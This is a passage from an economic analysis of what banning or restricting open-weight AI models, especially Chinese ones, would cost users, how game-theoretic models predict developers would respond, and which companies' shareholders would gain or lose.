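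The $24.8 billion figure measures savings that users could have had but did not take. A ban on open models in 2025 would not have cost them that amount, because they were already spending it. Not all of it would have been a true saving, either. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the figure leaves out the cost of switching, which Nagle says can be considerable in the short run. Some customers may also have been paying for reliability or safety that the tests do not measure, and some could have saved money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model.

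The number does matter in the longer term. If customers avoid open models because they haven't heard of the good ones, or because they wrongly believe that using one makes their data public, they may later learn otherwise and switch, and a ban would deprive them of the savings. Customers lose little from a ban if they avoid open models because closed ones are better for their purposes. Nagle and Yue list both kinds of explanation but cannot separate their effects.

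### What a ban would cost

A calculation in the same paper comes much closer to describing a ban. Nagle and Yue estimated what users of open models would pay if those models did not exist and each user had to move to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Spending across OpenRouter would have risen by 1.0% to 3.5%. The same percentage increase across the $35.1 billion market would be $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. The increase is small because few people were using open models and some closed models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite series, were already cheap.

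The calculation holds the prices of closed models constant, so it leaves out the loss from higher prices in the worked example. Users in that example lose $218.75 from the ban, but the calculation would put their loss at zero because none of them were using the open model. In 2025 closed models accounted for about 96% of spending on OpenRouter. If that share held across the $35.1 billion market, a 5% rise in closed prices would have cost customers about $1.7 billion, more than the top of Nagle and Yue's range.

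The calculation overstates the loss in one respect, because it assumes that everyone keeps using AI as much as before. If a company's monthly bill would rise from $100 to $400 for a service worth $250 to it, the company will cancel. It then loses $150 of surplus a month, rather than the extra $300 it would have paid to keep the service.

#### How quickly the 2025 figures aged

Traffic on OpenRouter has since changed almost beyond recognition. Taboga estimates weekly use of the closed models made by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, in trillions of tokens:

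| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from the four companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four companies' share fell sharply in six months, even as their traffic nearly tripled. Nagle and Yue's 80% covers every closed model, while Taboga's 23% covers only those of four American companies. The other 77% includes closed models from other companies, so the two figures can't be used to measure the decline in closed models' share. The direction is still clear, and it continued into the autumn. In the week to November 22, customers sent 210 trillion tokens through OpenRouter, at least 111 trillion of them through Chinese models, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

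However, OpenRouter is a poor guide to the market as a whole. It makes switching between models easy, so it attracts customers who are unusually willing to switch. Large companies that want a closed model often sign a contract with the developer instead. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, found that more than half of OpenRouter's usage came from outside the United States and that role-play and storytelling were surprisingly popular. They work for OpenRouter and one of its investors, and they describe its traffic as representative, but their findings make that hard to accept. A token used for a fantasy adventure also counts as much as one used for a legal contract, though the customer would probably pay less for it.

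Surveys of businesses show the same trend from a lower base. Menlo estimates that open models' share of business usage rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026, although they received only 4% of the spending. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open models' share of business customers' tokens on the data platform Databricks rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Open models' share of spending understates their importance because they are cheap, and a ban would deprive users of that low price.

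#### Estimates for 2026

In new estimates from August 2026, Yue put the extra cost of a ban on Chinese models at about $2 billion a year for OpenRouter's users and at $3 billion to $12 billion for the whole American economy. The second range is wide because it is hard to observe models that companies run for themselves. The figures appear in Sputnik Brasil's *EUA avaliam banir modelos chineses de IA aberta* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet summarises a South China Morning Post report.

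The $2 billion is plausible. Menlo put the average price of a million tokens at $0.13 for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, according to *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. In one week of September, OpenRouter's customers sent 61.2 trillion tokens through Chinese models, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Moving that traffic to closed models at an extra $0.57 per million tokens would cost about $1.8 billion a year. But some Chinese models are closed, and an American ban would not apply to the many OpenRouter customers who live elsewhere.

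Menlo estimates that businesses use open models for about 2,900 trillion tokens a month. By the same calculation, moving all of that use to closed models at average prices would cost much more, about $20 billion a year. This probably overstates the direct loss, because businesses would choose closed models that are cheaper than average and drop their least valuable uses. Like the estimate of up to $1.23 billion for 2025, it assumes that closed developers would not raise their prices.

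The losses from a ban would vary widely between companies. Ben Cera, founder of the start-up Polsia, says that moving to Chinese open models cut its monthly AI bill from $1.2 million to $100,000. A ban would cost Polsia up to $1.1 million a month if it could return to its old supplier at the old price. But Steve Hou of the research firm Silicon Data says that few American companies use Chinese models and that the direct effect would be small. His view was more persuasive in August, before the autumn's growth. If new open models keep costing more than earlier ones, as Kimi K3 did, he could still be right that the loss would be small.

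All of these estimates compare a ban with a future in which developers keep releasing good open models, which may not happen. Alderson notes that Meta kept the weights of its Muse Spark models private and that Alibaba has released some models only as a paid service. Moonshot added a condition to the licence of Kimi K2.6 requiring the largest businesses to display the model's name in their products. DeepSeek, however, has loosened its terms. If developers are going to stop publishing their best models anyway, these estimates overstate what users would lose from a ban.

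### Losses that prices do not record

Some users choose open models for reasons other than price, and the savings on tokens may be the smallest part of what they would lose. There is much less evidence about their other losses. Nagle and Yue left customised models out of their study and say that the value of open models as a base for other work could exceed everything they measured, but nobody has yet estimated that value.

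Control over data is the clearest of these benefits. Hugging Face kept that control when it used GLM 5.2 to investigate its break-in. Nagle told Eastwood that when companies run models themselves, "your data's never leaving your servers."

Hospitals have a use for the same feature, and *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) suggests that open models are now good enough for them to consider. In its test of decisions about cancer treatment, only three models offered a combination of score and cost that no other model beat. The open models GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 scored 0.322 at a cost of $2.07 and 0.325 at $3.73, while the closed Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.372 at $20.68. A hospital that can send patient records to Anthropic might well pay over five times the cost of GLM-5.1 for a score 14% higher. One that can't would lose the use of AI for this task if the open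 models disappeared. The test does not establish how many hospitals are unable to send their records out.

Open models are not always the better choice for users who need privacy. Taboga points out that banks, hospitals and public bodies often want a supplier they can hold legally responsible, and a downloaded model does not come with one. Running a model in-house also takes expensive chips and specialist staff. Few users would therefore lose the privacy of running an open model in-house, but those who did might have no good substitute.

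A downloaded model also stays the same until its user changes it. This matters to a business that has spent months testing a model, since every change means testing again. Closed developers offer some of this stability by selling dated versions, and Nagle and Yue list two from different months for GPT-4 alone. But the customer depends on the developer to keep the old version running, as Anthropic's customers found when it switched off two models in June 2026. A developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy, but it cannot automatically fix the copy's security flaws either.

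Few businesses benefit directly from adapting models. According to 观察者网's summary, Menlo found that the share of AI developers who train models further for their own purposes rose from 6% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, and 91% of those developers relied on outside partners. But one company's adaptation can reach many people. For example, every programmer who uses Composer 2 in Anysphere's Cursor benefits from a modified version of Kimi.

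Users could still adapt some models under a ban. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an intermediate form of release that lets customers fine-tune a closed model through the developer's own service, as OpenAI does with GPT-5. But customers can't take the fine-tuned model elsewhere. They also can't compress it to fit cheaper hardware, an ability Alderson counts among the main attractions of having the weights. If the developer doubles the price, customers must pay or repeat the fine-tuning on another model.

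Independent researchers would lose the ability to study the inner workings of new models. Anyone with paid access can question a closed model and score the answers, as the cancer study did with both open and closed models. Only someone with the weights can examine the calculations inside the model, change them to see what happens, or repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same file. Because open models had been matching the best closed scores within about three months, outside researchers could study models not far behind the frontier in this way. If new releases stopped, they could still study the old files, but their results would gradually become less relevant to the models people use. Researchers already mostly can't study how training data shapes a model's behaviour, because few developers of open models publish the data.

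A ban could also stop new companies from forming. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 American companies and organisations, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, warned in July 2026 that banning Chinese models would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic. The signatories had an interest in overstating the danger, and a prediction in a lobbying letter is weak evidence. But losing a cheap open model can still make a start-up unprofitable. For example, a start-up might charge each customer $20 a month and spend $9 of that on staff and other costs. If an open model costs it $3 per customer, it keeps $8. If the cheapest adequate closed model costs $12, it loses $1 on every customer and has to raise its price or close.

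Anthropic and OpenAI sell programming tools as well as models, so a start-up that makes such tools and has no open alternative would have to buy access to a model from a competitor. Menlo's figures suggest that such start-ups can survive. The AI companies' own programming tools grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, and everyone else's still almost tripled, to $10 billion. But some of that growth came from products built on open models, so it does not show how the start-ups would fare without them. When a start-up does fail, the public loses less than its whole revenue, because many of its customers can buy something similar elsewhere. The public may lose more from products that nobody tries to build.

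People in poorer countries have the most to gain from a cheap model, at least in principle. Nagle told Eastwood that countries without much to spend will turn to open models. His prediction is reasonable, but OpenRouter's large foreign traffic does not confirm it, because customers outside the United States could be in rich countries such as Germany as easily as in poorer ones such as Ghana.

Free weights also don't come with the computers needed to run them. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) warns that the high cost of computing can keep businesses dependent on the large AI companies even as more models become open. It adds that some companies publish only smaller or older versions of their best models. So for most people in poor countries, the practical benefit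 of a large open model is that hosting companies offer it at a low price. Small models are an exception because they can run on a laptop or phone.

How much these users would lose depends on which government acts and what it forbids. An American ban on using Chinese models would not stop a clinic in Nairobi from running Qwen. But if a licensing rule stopped American companies from publishing weights, the clinic would lose access to future versions of Gemma and gpt-oss and depend more on Chinese developers.

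## What formal models of openness predict

Most estimates of what a ban would cost assume that prices, and developers' choices between open and closed release, would otherwise stay the same. A new rule can change both. A developer might charge little for its model this year because it hopes to keep its customers next year. If a rule makes those customers likely to leave, the developer no longer benefits from the low price and raises it.

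Economists study such responses with game theory, which works out what each party will do when everyone anticipates everyone else's choices. Most published game-theory research on open AI examines rules that require or reward openness, such as the European exemption, rather than rules that limit it. The equations can still give some idea of what a restriction would do, but that is an inference from the research, not one of its findings.

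### Why a company publishes its weights

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, treats the decision whether to publish a language model as a choice between faster progress and immediate income. In the game Habibi analyzes, a technology company owns some of the software products that could use the model, and other companies own the rest. If the company publishes the model, outsiders use and improve it, which makes the company's own products more profitable. If it keeps the model closed, it can charge outsiders for access, but it has to make all the improvements itself. Outsiders who refuse to pay will use a rival open model and improve that instead.

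The company publishes its model if it is only slightly better than the best open one, since few outsiders would pay much for access. If the lead is large enough, it keeps the model closed. The choice also depends on the company's share of the products that use the model. A company with few products of its own gains little from a better model and would rather sell access. One that owns most of the products already makes most of the improvements itself and has little need of outsiders. Companies between these extremes are the most inclined to publish.

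Actual releases fit the prediction about quality. Habibi found that a model scoring 10 points above the best existing open model, on a 100-point scale, was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. There is also some evidence that outsiders respond to a release. After Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023, language-model researchers made 40% to 140% more contributions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, depending on the method and the period. Their activity had already been rising faster than the comparison group's, so the release may not explain all of the increase.

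Moonshot does not fit this theory well, because it published Kimi K3 without having many other products. The game leaves out some motives that probably matter to Chinese developers, such as winning the trust of foreign users.

Short-term income alone does not seem to explain why companies publish as much as they do. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, fitted a game-theoretic model to data from Hugging Face and found that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They attribute the rest to later benefits. People who adapt an open model produce knowledge that its owner can use in the next version, which then attracts more users. Jamison and Yu did not observe these later benefits directly, but assumed that companies choose the most profitable level of openness and calculated how large the benefits must be to justify it. Some of that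 amount could come from something else, such as government support.

### When openness helps a competitor

A developer that publishes a lot can also make it easier for its customers to leave. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) models this problem as a game with two periods. In the first, an incumbent developer (Alibaba is one of the paper's examples) is the only supplier. It sets a fee per unit of use and a level of openness, which covers weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. A deployer then decides how much work to put into adapting the model, and more work means a better product and more use. In the second period, an entrant offers another model at a low fee, and the deployer chooses between the two.

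In the main numerical example, the deployer earns $5 per unit of use, and the incumbent charges a fee of either $2.50 or $0.50 per unit. (The paper gives no currency; dollars are used here for readability.) Openness, η, ranges from 0 to 1.5. Adapting the model well enough to get Q units of use costs Q²/(1 + η), so the deployer's first-period profit is (5 − fee) × Q − Q²/(1 + η), which is highest at Q = (1 + η)(5 − fee)/2. At the high fee, use rises from 1.25 units with no openness to 3.125 with full openness, so openness raises the incumbent's first-period income.

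In the second period, the incumbent risks losing the deployer to an entrant. If the deployer stays, its experience with the incumbent's model divides its adaptation costs by 1 + kQ, where Q is its use in the first period and k measures how valuable the experience is. If it switches, the experience is worthless, but the tools and documentation that the incumbent published also help with the entrant's model and divide the costs by 1 + η. If fees and openness are equal in the second period, the deployer stays only if kQ is at least as large as η. The incumbent can ensure this in the first period by publishing less, or by cutting its fee so that the deployer uses the model more.

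| Strategy | Value of experience (k) | First-period fee | First-period openness | What the deployer does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Up to 0.192 | $2.50 | 1.5 | Switches to the entrant |
| Defend | 0.192 to 0.237 | $2.50 | 0.32 to 0.42 | Stays |
| Dominate | 0.237 to 0.267 | $0.50 | 1.14 to 1.5 | Stays |

When experience is worth little, the incumbent could keep the deployer only by publishing almost nothing, which would cost too much income in the first period. It therefore publishes everything, charges the high fee and lets the deployer go. Once experience is worth more, it cuts openness by almost four-fifths to keep the deployer. When experience is worth still more, the incumbent does better by cutting the fee. The deployer then uses the model so much that it stays even though the incumbent publishes a lot. The table stops at 0.267 because Xu and colleagues study only cases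 in which the incumbent would always lose the deployer by publishing everything.

### The openness trap

If the government requires full openness, the incumbent can't keep the deployer, so it charges the high fee until the deployer leaves. A Harvest incumbent already charges the high fee, so the requirement doesn't change its behavior.

A Defend incumbent was already charging the high fee, so the only change is that it publishes more. With k at 0.21, the formulas show total profits and consumer surplus rising from $57.90 to $154.20. The incumbent loses only about $0.20, so withholding the material had gained it very little while costing everyone else a combined total of nearly $97.

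A Dominate incumbent charged the low fee to keep the deployer for the second period. Since it will now lose the deployer, it raises the fee from $0.50 to $2.50. With k at 0.26, first-period use falls from 5.4 units to 3.1 even though the model is more open, while second-period use rises only from 13.6 to 14.1.

| k = 0.26 | No rule (Dominate) | Compulsory full openness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
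| Incumbent's profit | $9.50 | $7.80 | −$1.70 |
| Entrant's profit | $0 | $7.00 | +$7.00 |
| Deployer's profit | $42.70 | $35.50 | −$7.10 |
| Consumer surplus | $106.60 | $103.80 | −$2.80 |
| Total | $158.70 | $154.20 | −$4.60 |

Only the entrant gains, and the deployer loses the most, even though such a rule might be meant to help it. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. It occurs when the loss from the higher fee in the first period exceeds the gain from easier adaptation in the second.

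In this example, the paper's formulas place the trap only between k = 0.257 and k = 0.267, which is less than 4% of the range the paper studies. Between 0.237 and 0.257, compulsory openness still makes the incumbent raise its fee, but the total rises anyway. The example is therefore better evidence that developers' responses matter than that compulsory openness usually does harm.

A subsidy can cause a similar response. In another of the paper's examples, the low fee is $0.80 and the government pays deployers $0.50 per unit of use. For some values of k, the incumbent then switches from Dominate to Defend. It publishes less and raises its fee to $2.50, so the deployer pays $2.00 per unit net of the subsidy, up from $0.80 before it was introduced.

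#### When experience carries over

The trap depends on experience with one model being useless with a rival's. In practice, a company that has learned to test one model's answers can probably reuse some of that knowledge on the next. Xu and colleagues allow for this by letting experience with the incumbent's model also lower the cost of adapting the entrant's, though by less. The deployer can then leave more easily, and a low fee is less effective at keeping it. If the incumbent would not have charged the low fee anyway, compulsory openness can't make it abandon that fee.

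Very little carry-over is enough to remove the trap. In the main example, experience needs to help with the entrant's model only about a fiftieth as much as it helps with the incumbent's. The Dominate strategy disappears at about a fifteenth. Nobody has yet measured how much experience carries over between real models. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring it by giving teams different amounts of practice on one model, then comparing how much work they need to adapt that model and a rival to new tasks.

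The trap also disappears if published material is less useful to people adapting a competitor's model. In the main example, the trap exists only if published material helps with the entrant's model at least two-thirds as much as the basic game assumes. Below that level, the incumbent still withholds material in some cases until the figure falls to two-ninths. Withholding weights therefore does not prove that forcing a developer to publish them would backfire.

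The results also depend on the cost of entering the market, though they change little if entry costs almost nothing. If entry costs between about $2.80 and $7.00 in the main example, the incumbent can limit what it publishes just enough to make entry unprofitable, then charge the high fee in the second period without competition, a strategy Xu and colleagues call Exclude. Compulsory openness lets the entrant in, and in their example the total rises even after subtracting the cost of entry.

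### Rewarding openness with a threshold

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies a regulator that makes closed models more expensive instead of forbidding them. A generalist owns a general-purpose model with performance α₀, and a specialist adapts it to a particular job, raising its performance to α₁. The generalist chooses a level of openness ω between 0 (no release) and 1 (everything public). If ω is below a threshold θ set by the regulator, the generalist pays a penalty p, which represents the cost of the duties that open models are exempt from.

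The adapted model earns revenue equal to its performance. Before the generalist chooses ω, the two companies bargain over δ, the share of revenue it would receive from a closed model. Their payoffs are:

- Generalist: (εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω), minus p if ω is below θ
- Specialist: (1 − δ(1 − ω))α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

Here ε is the value of a good reputation for openness and c is the cost of running the model per unit of performance. A more open generalist gives up revenue and spends more on documentation and safe release. In return it gains reputation and saves on computing, which the specialist now pays for. The specialist keeps more of the revenue and can improve the model more cheaply.

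The specialist improves the model until a little more performance would cost as much as it earns, that is, until 2(α₁ − α₀)/ω = 1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω. Rearranging gives its best response:

α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2

With α₀ = 1, δ = 0.5 and c = 0.1, final performance is 1 + (1 − 0 − 0.1)/2 = 1.45 at full openness and 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.25 − 0.05)/2 = 1.175 at half openness. Halving openness cuts the improvement by about 60%, from 0.45 to 0.175, because any given improvement costs twice as much and the specialist keeps only 0.7 of each extra unit of performance, down from 0.9. The specialist's payoff falls from 1.10 to 0.76.

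For a given bargain, the generalist prefers meeting the threshold to staying closed if the penalty is larger than θ[(δ − ε − c)α₁ + α₀]. A stricter threshold therefore requires a proportionally larger penalty. A better starting model also requires a larger penalty, other things being equal. If the penalty is too small, the generalist stays closed and pays it, and neither company gains anything. If both the penalty and the threshold are very high, the generalist may withdraw the model altogether.

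When the penalty works, who gains depends on the model's initial performance, α₀. With a weak model, both companies can gain. In one example, α₀ is 0.1 and the generalist would stay almost completely closed without a rule. A threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05 lead it to open up, and final performance rises from 0.10 to 0.27. The specialist's payoff rises from 0.048 to 0.109, and the generalist's from 0.048 to 0.058. With a strong model, the generalist gives up valuable revenue from access, and the specialist gains at its expense. The game has only one generalist and leaves out safety, so it does not cover competition between developers or misuse.

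### What a limit on openness would do

Xu, Qiu and their colleagues do not analyse a ceiling on openness, so the results in this part are inferences from their equations. The totals leave out any harm that a restriction prevents.

In the game with an incumbent and an entrant, the effect of a restriction depends on which developers it applies to. The table shows the results of applying three rules to the earlier case where k is 0.26. The first limits both developers to an openness of 0.75, half the maximum, in both periods. The second puts the same limit on the incumbent alone, as a licensing rule would if it couldn't reach a foreign entrant. The third bans the entrant's model.

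| k = 0.26 | No rule | Ceiling on both | Ceiling on incumbent only | Entrant banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's profit | $9.50 | $7.50 | $5.50 | $22.10 |
| Entrant's profit | $0 | $0 | $4.90 | $0 |
| Deployer's profit | $42.70 | $15.40 | $24.90 | $22.30 |
| Consumer surplus | $106.60 | $18.70 | $50.80 | $45.40 |
| Total | $158.70 | $41.70 | $86.10 | $89.80 |

A ceiling on both developers' openness lowers the incumbent's profit, even though the incumbent keeps its customer. The ceiling makes adaptation more expensive, so the deployer uses the model less. The incumbent can no longer make up for a low fee with revenue from later use, so it raises the fee to $2.50. In this example, requiring openness and limiting it can each lead a developer to give up a low price.

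When the ceiling binds only the incumbent, the deployer switches to the entrant in the second period, and the incumbent earns even less than under a ceiling on both.

The incumbent gains only from the ban on the entrant, which more than doubles its profit by letting it charge $2.50 in the second period without losing the deployer. It also becomes fully open, because its published material can no longer help a competitor. A ban on one company's open model could therefore lead another company to publish more, if the second company is not restricted itself.

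These numbers probably overstate the harm from a ceiling. Openness in this game includes documentation and tools, which a developer can provide without publishing its weights, and customers can fine-tune some closed models. The game also assumes that the two AI models are equally capable, which makes losing one more harmful.

In the game with a generalist and a specialist, capping openness at one half would not affect a generalist that already prefers to stay closed, as the owner of a strong model usually does. It would affect generalists that wanted to be more open than that, and the specialists that rely on them. If the generalist would otherwise have been fully open and the bargain stayed the same, the specialist's payoff would fall from 1.10 to 0.76, using the earlier figures. The game has no second generalist, so it can't show customers moving to a closed competitor, which is how a restriction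 would produce a windfall.

Habibi comes closest to studying a restriction directly. In one calculation, Habibi reduces the rate at which outsiders' work improves an open model from 0.5 to 0.1, a drop that regulation could cause. A company whose model is only slightly better than the open alternative loses, because it would have published its model and benefited from outsiders' work. A company with a large lead gains, because the open alternative improves more slowly and customers will pay more for access. Habibi concludes that a company with a large lead would have an incentive to lobby for such regulation, and one with a small lead to support open development. A company might therefore change its position on regulation as its lead grows or shrinks.

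The same game gives another reason to expect higher prices after a ban. A developer that plans to stay closed charges less than the price that would bring in the most money now, because customers who left would help improve the open model. If a ban stopped customers from using the open model, the developer would lose this incentive to keep its price down. An American ban would only weaken that incentive, since users abroad could keep improving the open model.

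A restriction could also discourage publication before it takes effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a model costs its developer $10 million and brings in $4 million now and $7 million later. The developer would make $1 million, so it publishes. A one-in-five chance that a future law will wipe out the later $7 million reduces its expected value to $5.6 million. Publishing would then lose $0.4 million on average, so the developer keeps the model closed even though publishing it is still legal. If Jamison and Yu are right that most of the return comes later, developers may be quite sensitive to such a risk, though they would also have an incentive to release before the law takes effect.

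## Shareholders: which companies gain and which lose

How a restriction affects a company's profits depends on what the company sells. Anthropic's owners benefit when customers pay a lot for access to a model. Nvidia's owners would generally prefer models to be free, because people use cheap models more and every use requires chips. The effect also depends on the type of rule, so the table compares the likely effects of two American rules: a ban on business use of Chinese open models, and an approval requirement that delays American releases but can't be enforced against developers in China.

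| Type of company | Ban on using Chinese open models | Approval rule for American developers |
|---|---|---|
| American closed developers | Win customers and can charge more | Still face Chinese competition, and may need approval themselves |
| Chinese open developers | Lose American revenue | Gain users while American models wait |
| American open developers | Gain users | Lose time and users |
| American hosts | Lose their most popular models | Lose some American models |
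| Chip makers | Could gain or lose | Little change |
| Cloud companies | Lose some customers for computing, earn more from closed models | Little change |
| Deployers | Pay more | Have less choice |

### Closed developers

A ban would bring closed developers some new customers and let them charge existing ones more. Even a small change in revenue can greatly affect their profits, because they commit to much of their spending in advance. Anthropic, which filed for an initial public offering (IPO) in October 2026, has $637 billion of computing commitments, according to *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026). These commitments run for years and require minimum payments however little capacity the company uses, while many of its customers pay by usage and have made no multiyear commitment.

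Suppose a hypothetical developer has annual revenue of $50 billion, owes $40 billion a year for computing and has no other costs. If a ban lets it raise prices by 5% without losing customers, its profit rises from $10 billion to $12.5 billion, or by 25%. If a cheap open model forces it to cut prices by 5%, its profit falls by 25%.

Companies must describe the risks to investors in the filing, known as a Form S-1. According to the summary in Zhou (2026), *The China Clause*, Anthropic warns that distillation could make its models less distinctive and let rivals launch products at lower cost. It also warns that stricter regulation in Western countries could help competitors elsewhere move faster, and that export restrictions like those of June 2026 could return, last longer or cover more models. Those restrictions kept Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's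 lonely island*. A shareholder might therefore welcome a ban on Kimi and still worry about the government's power to block models.

Risk factors are weak evidence of how much a risk matters, because companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk they can think of and rarely attach probabilities. A more informative figure in the filing is the share of Anthropic's revenue that came from customers who were breaking its rules, which was 5% to 7% in the first nine months of 2026. Fried reports that some outside experts think much of this was distillation. If so, stopping it would reduce Anthropic's revenue at first, though the company would presumably accept that to slow down its competitors.

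### Why switching costs and bundles limit the gain

Closed developers gain less from a ban on open models when switching to those models would be expensive for their customers. Suppose a bank uses a closed model and would pay up to $105,000 a month for it rather than do without AI. An open model would cost $40,000 a month, but the bank would also have to rewrite software, retrain staff and repeat security checks. Spread over the time the bank expects to use the open model, that work would cost $70,000 a month. The open model would effectively cost $110,000 a month, so the closed developer can already charge the full $105,000 and would gain nothing from a ban. If switching cost only $20,000 a month, the developer could charge no more than $60,000 while the open model was available. A ban would let it charge up to $45,000 a month more.

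Taboga attributes these switching costs to conversation histories that don't transfer between services, coding agents connected to a company's own systems, access permissions, and prompts and tests written for a particular model. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, argues that the company's real protection is Claude Code, a programming tool that customers have built into the systems they use to test and release software. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, and that switching costs last longer.

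Customers also tend to buy more than a model. Taboga divides an AI service into the model and five other parts: the software that directs the model, the tools it can use, the search systems that give it current information, the computers it runs on, and contractual promises about reliability and security. Publishing weights makes only the model available. Soon after Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand.

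A ban would probably bring closed developers the less profitable kind of business, at least at first. A company that runs its product on Qwen has usually built the rest of the system itself or bought it elsewhere, so if it had to move to Claude, it might buy only access to the model. Taboga writes that the complete system earns a higher margin than model access alone.

Some customers do leave, however. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, and one developer whom Taboga cites put the cost of an hour of AI-assisted programming at about $10 with a leading American model and under 50 cents with DeepSeek. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, calling the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". It also describes a company that accidentally spent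 half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month, and a bill that large gives a company reason to look at alternatives.

New customers have no switching costs, since they haven't yet built anything around a model. A ban would therefore raise a closed developer's future profits more than its current ones.

### Open developers, hosts and deployers

A Chinese developer would lose its American sales under a ban, and possibly some customers elsewhere who worried that their own governments would follow. Other open developers could gain. Users who want to run a model on their own machines and can no longer choose Moonshot's Kimi are more likely to try Nvidia's Nemotron or Google's Gemma than to give up running one themselves. A rule against Moonshot alone might help its Chinese competitor Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models and runs Z.ai, more than it helped Anthropic.

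Hosts compete so closely on price that they make little profit on each token, which limits their long-run losses, but they could lose much more in the short run. Suppose a host rents chips for $8 million a month, earns $9 million from running open models, and loses 60% of its traffic to a ban. If it can immediately rent out the idle chips at cost, it loses only the $0.6 million of monthly profit it made on that traffic. If it can't, it loses $5.4 million of revenue a month and still has to pay for all the chips. A small host might fail before it found other customers, whereas the loss would be minor for a large cloud company.

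Deployers' shareholders lose when the model in their product becomes more expensive, but they lose less if competitors face the same increase. If every travel site used Qwen, a ban would raise all their costs, and they could pass much of the increase on to customers. If only one site used it, that site would have to absorb most of the increase or lose customers. A deployer that already paid for a closed model could gain from the ban if its supplier didn't raise the price, because competitors using Qwen would lose their cost advantage.

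### Owners of complements

Sellers of chips and computing want models to be cheap. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that buyers want 100 − 10p units of AI service at a total price of p dollars each. Each unit requires $3 of computing, of which $2 is profit for the chip and cloud companies. If the model is free, buyers pay $3 and use 70 units, so those companies earn $140. If the model's owner adds a $3 fee, buyers pay $6 and use 40 units, so the chip and cloud companies earn $80. They lose $60 even though their own prices haven't changed. They would be willing to spend up to that much on developing a free model, which helps explain why Nvidia publishes models.

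The example leaves out how the model's owner spends its $120 in fees. Closed developers spend heavily on training. If this one spends $90 on computing, and the sellers make the same two-thirds margin, the sellers earn $60 and break even. If it spends more, they come out ahead. Customers like Anthropic, which has $637 billion in computing commitments, make this possible. A ban might therefore help chip makers on balance, though Nvidia led the campaign against restrictions in July, so its managers presumably don't expect it to.

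Chip makers may have another reason to prefer open models. A few very large customers can bargain harder than thousands of small ones, and can more easily afford to design their own chips.

### Companies with interests on both sides

Amazon owns stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, and it also sells computing to customers who run open models. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a ban adds $50 billion to the value of a closed developer in which a cloud company owns 15%. The cloud company's stake gains $7.5 billion. The ban also costs it $400 million a year in profit from customers who were running open models. If investors value that profit at 20 times the annual amount, the loss is $8 billion, and the company is $500 million worse off overall. But if half the lost profit returns because those customers move to closed models on the same cloud, the loss is $4 billion and the company comes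 out $3.5 billion ahead.

That second case may be closer to reality. Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing and collect a fee on the marketplace sales. But they may have little say in what Anthropic does. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of its non-voting shares are mainly strategic business partners. They have the same economic rights as ordinary shareholders, so they would share in any windfall from a ban, but they generally can't vote on the company's affairs.

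Microsoft's stake in OpenAI puts it in a similar position to Amazon. But it joined Nvidia and Meta in opposing broad limits on open weights, as International Business Times' *Washington Is Weighing Curbs On Chinese AI* (2026) reports.

OpenAI and Google make most of their model revenue by selling access to closed models, but they also publish smaller models that customers can run on their own hardware. A ban limited to Chinese models would help both their closed and open models. A rule against all open weights would remove their own free models too, but that loss might be small for them. Taboga compares their open releases to how software companies in the 1990s learned to support free software and charge for the services around it. Microsoft, for example, was hostile to the free operating system Linux before it started selling Linux on its cloud.

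Meta's interests have changed most. When it published its leading models, it benefited from outsiders' improvements and had reason to oppose limits. Now that its Muse Spark models are closed, a ban would remove some of their competition, and Meta no longer needs other developers' models to be cheap because it has a strong one of its own. But Meta still makes most of its money from advertising, so it would gain much less from higher model prices than Anthropic would.

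### Share prices after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

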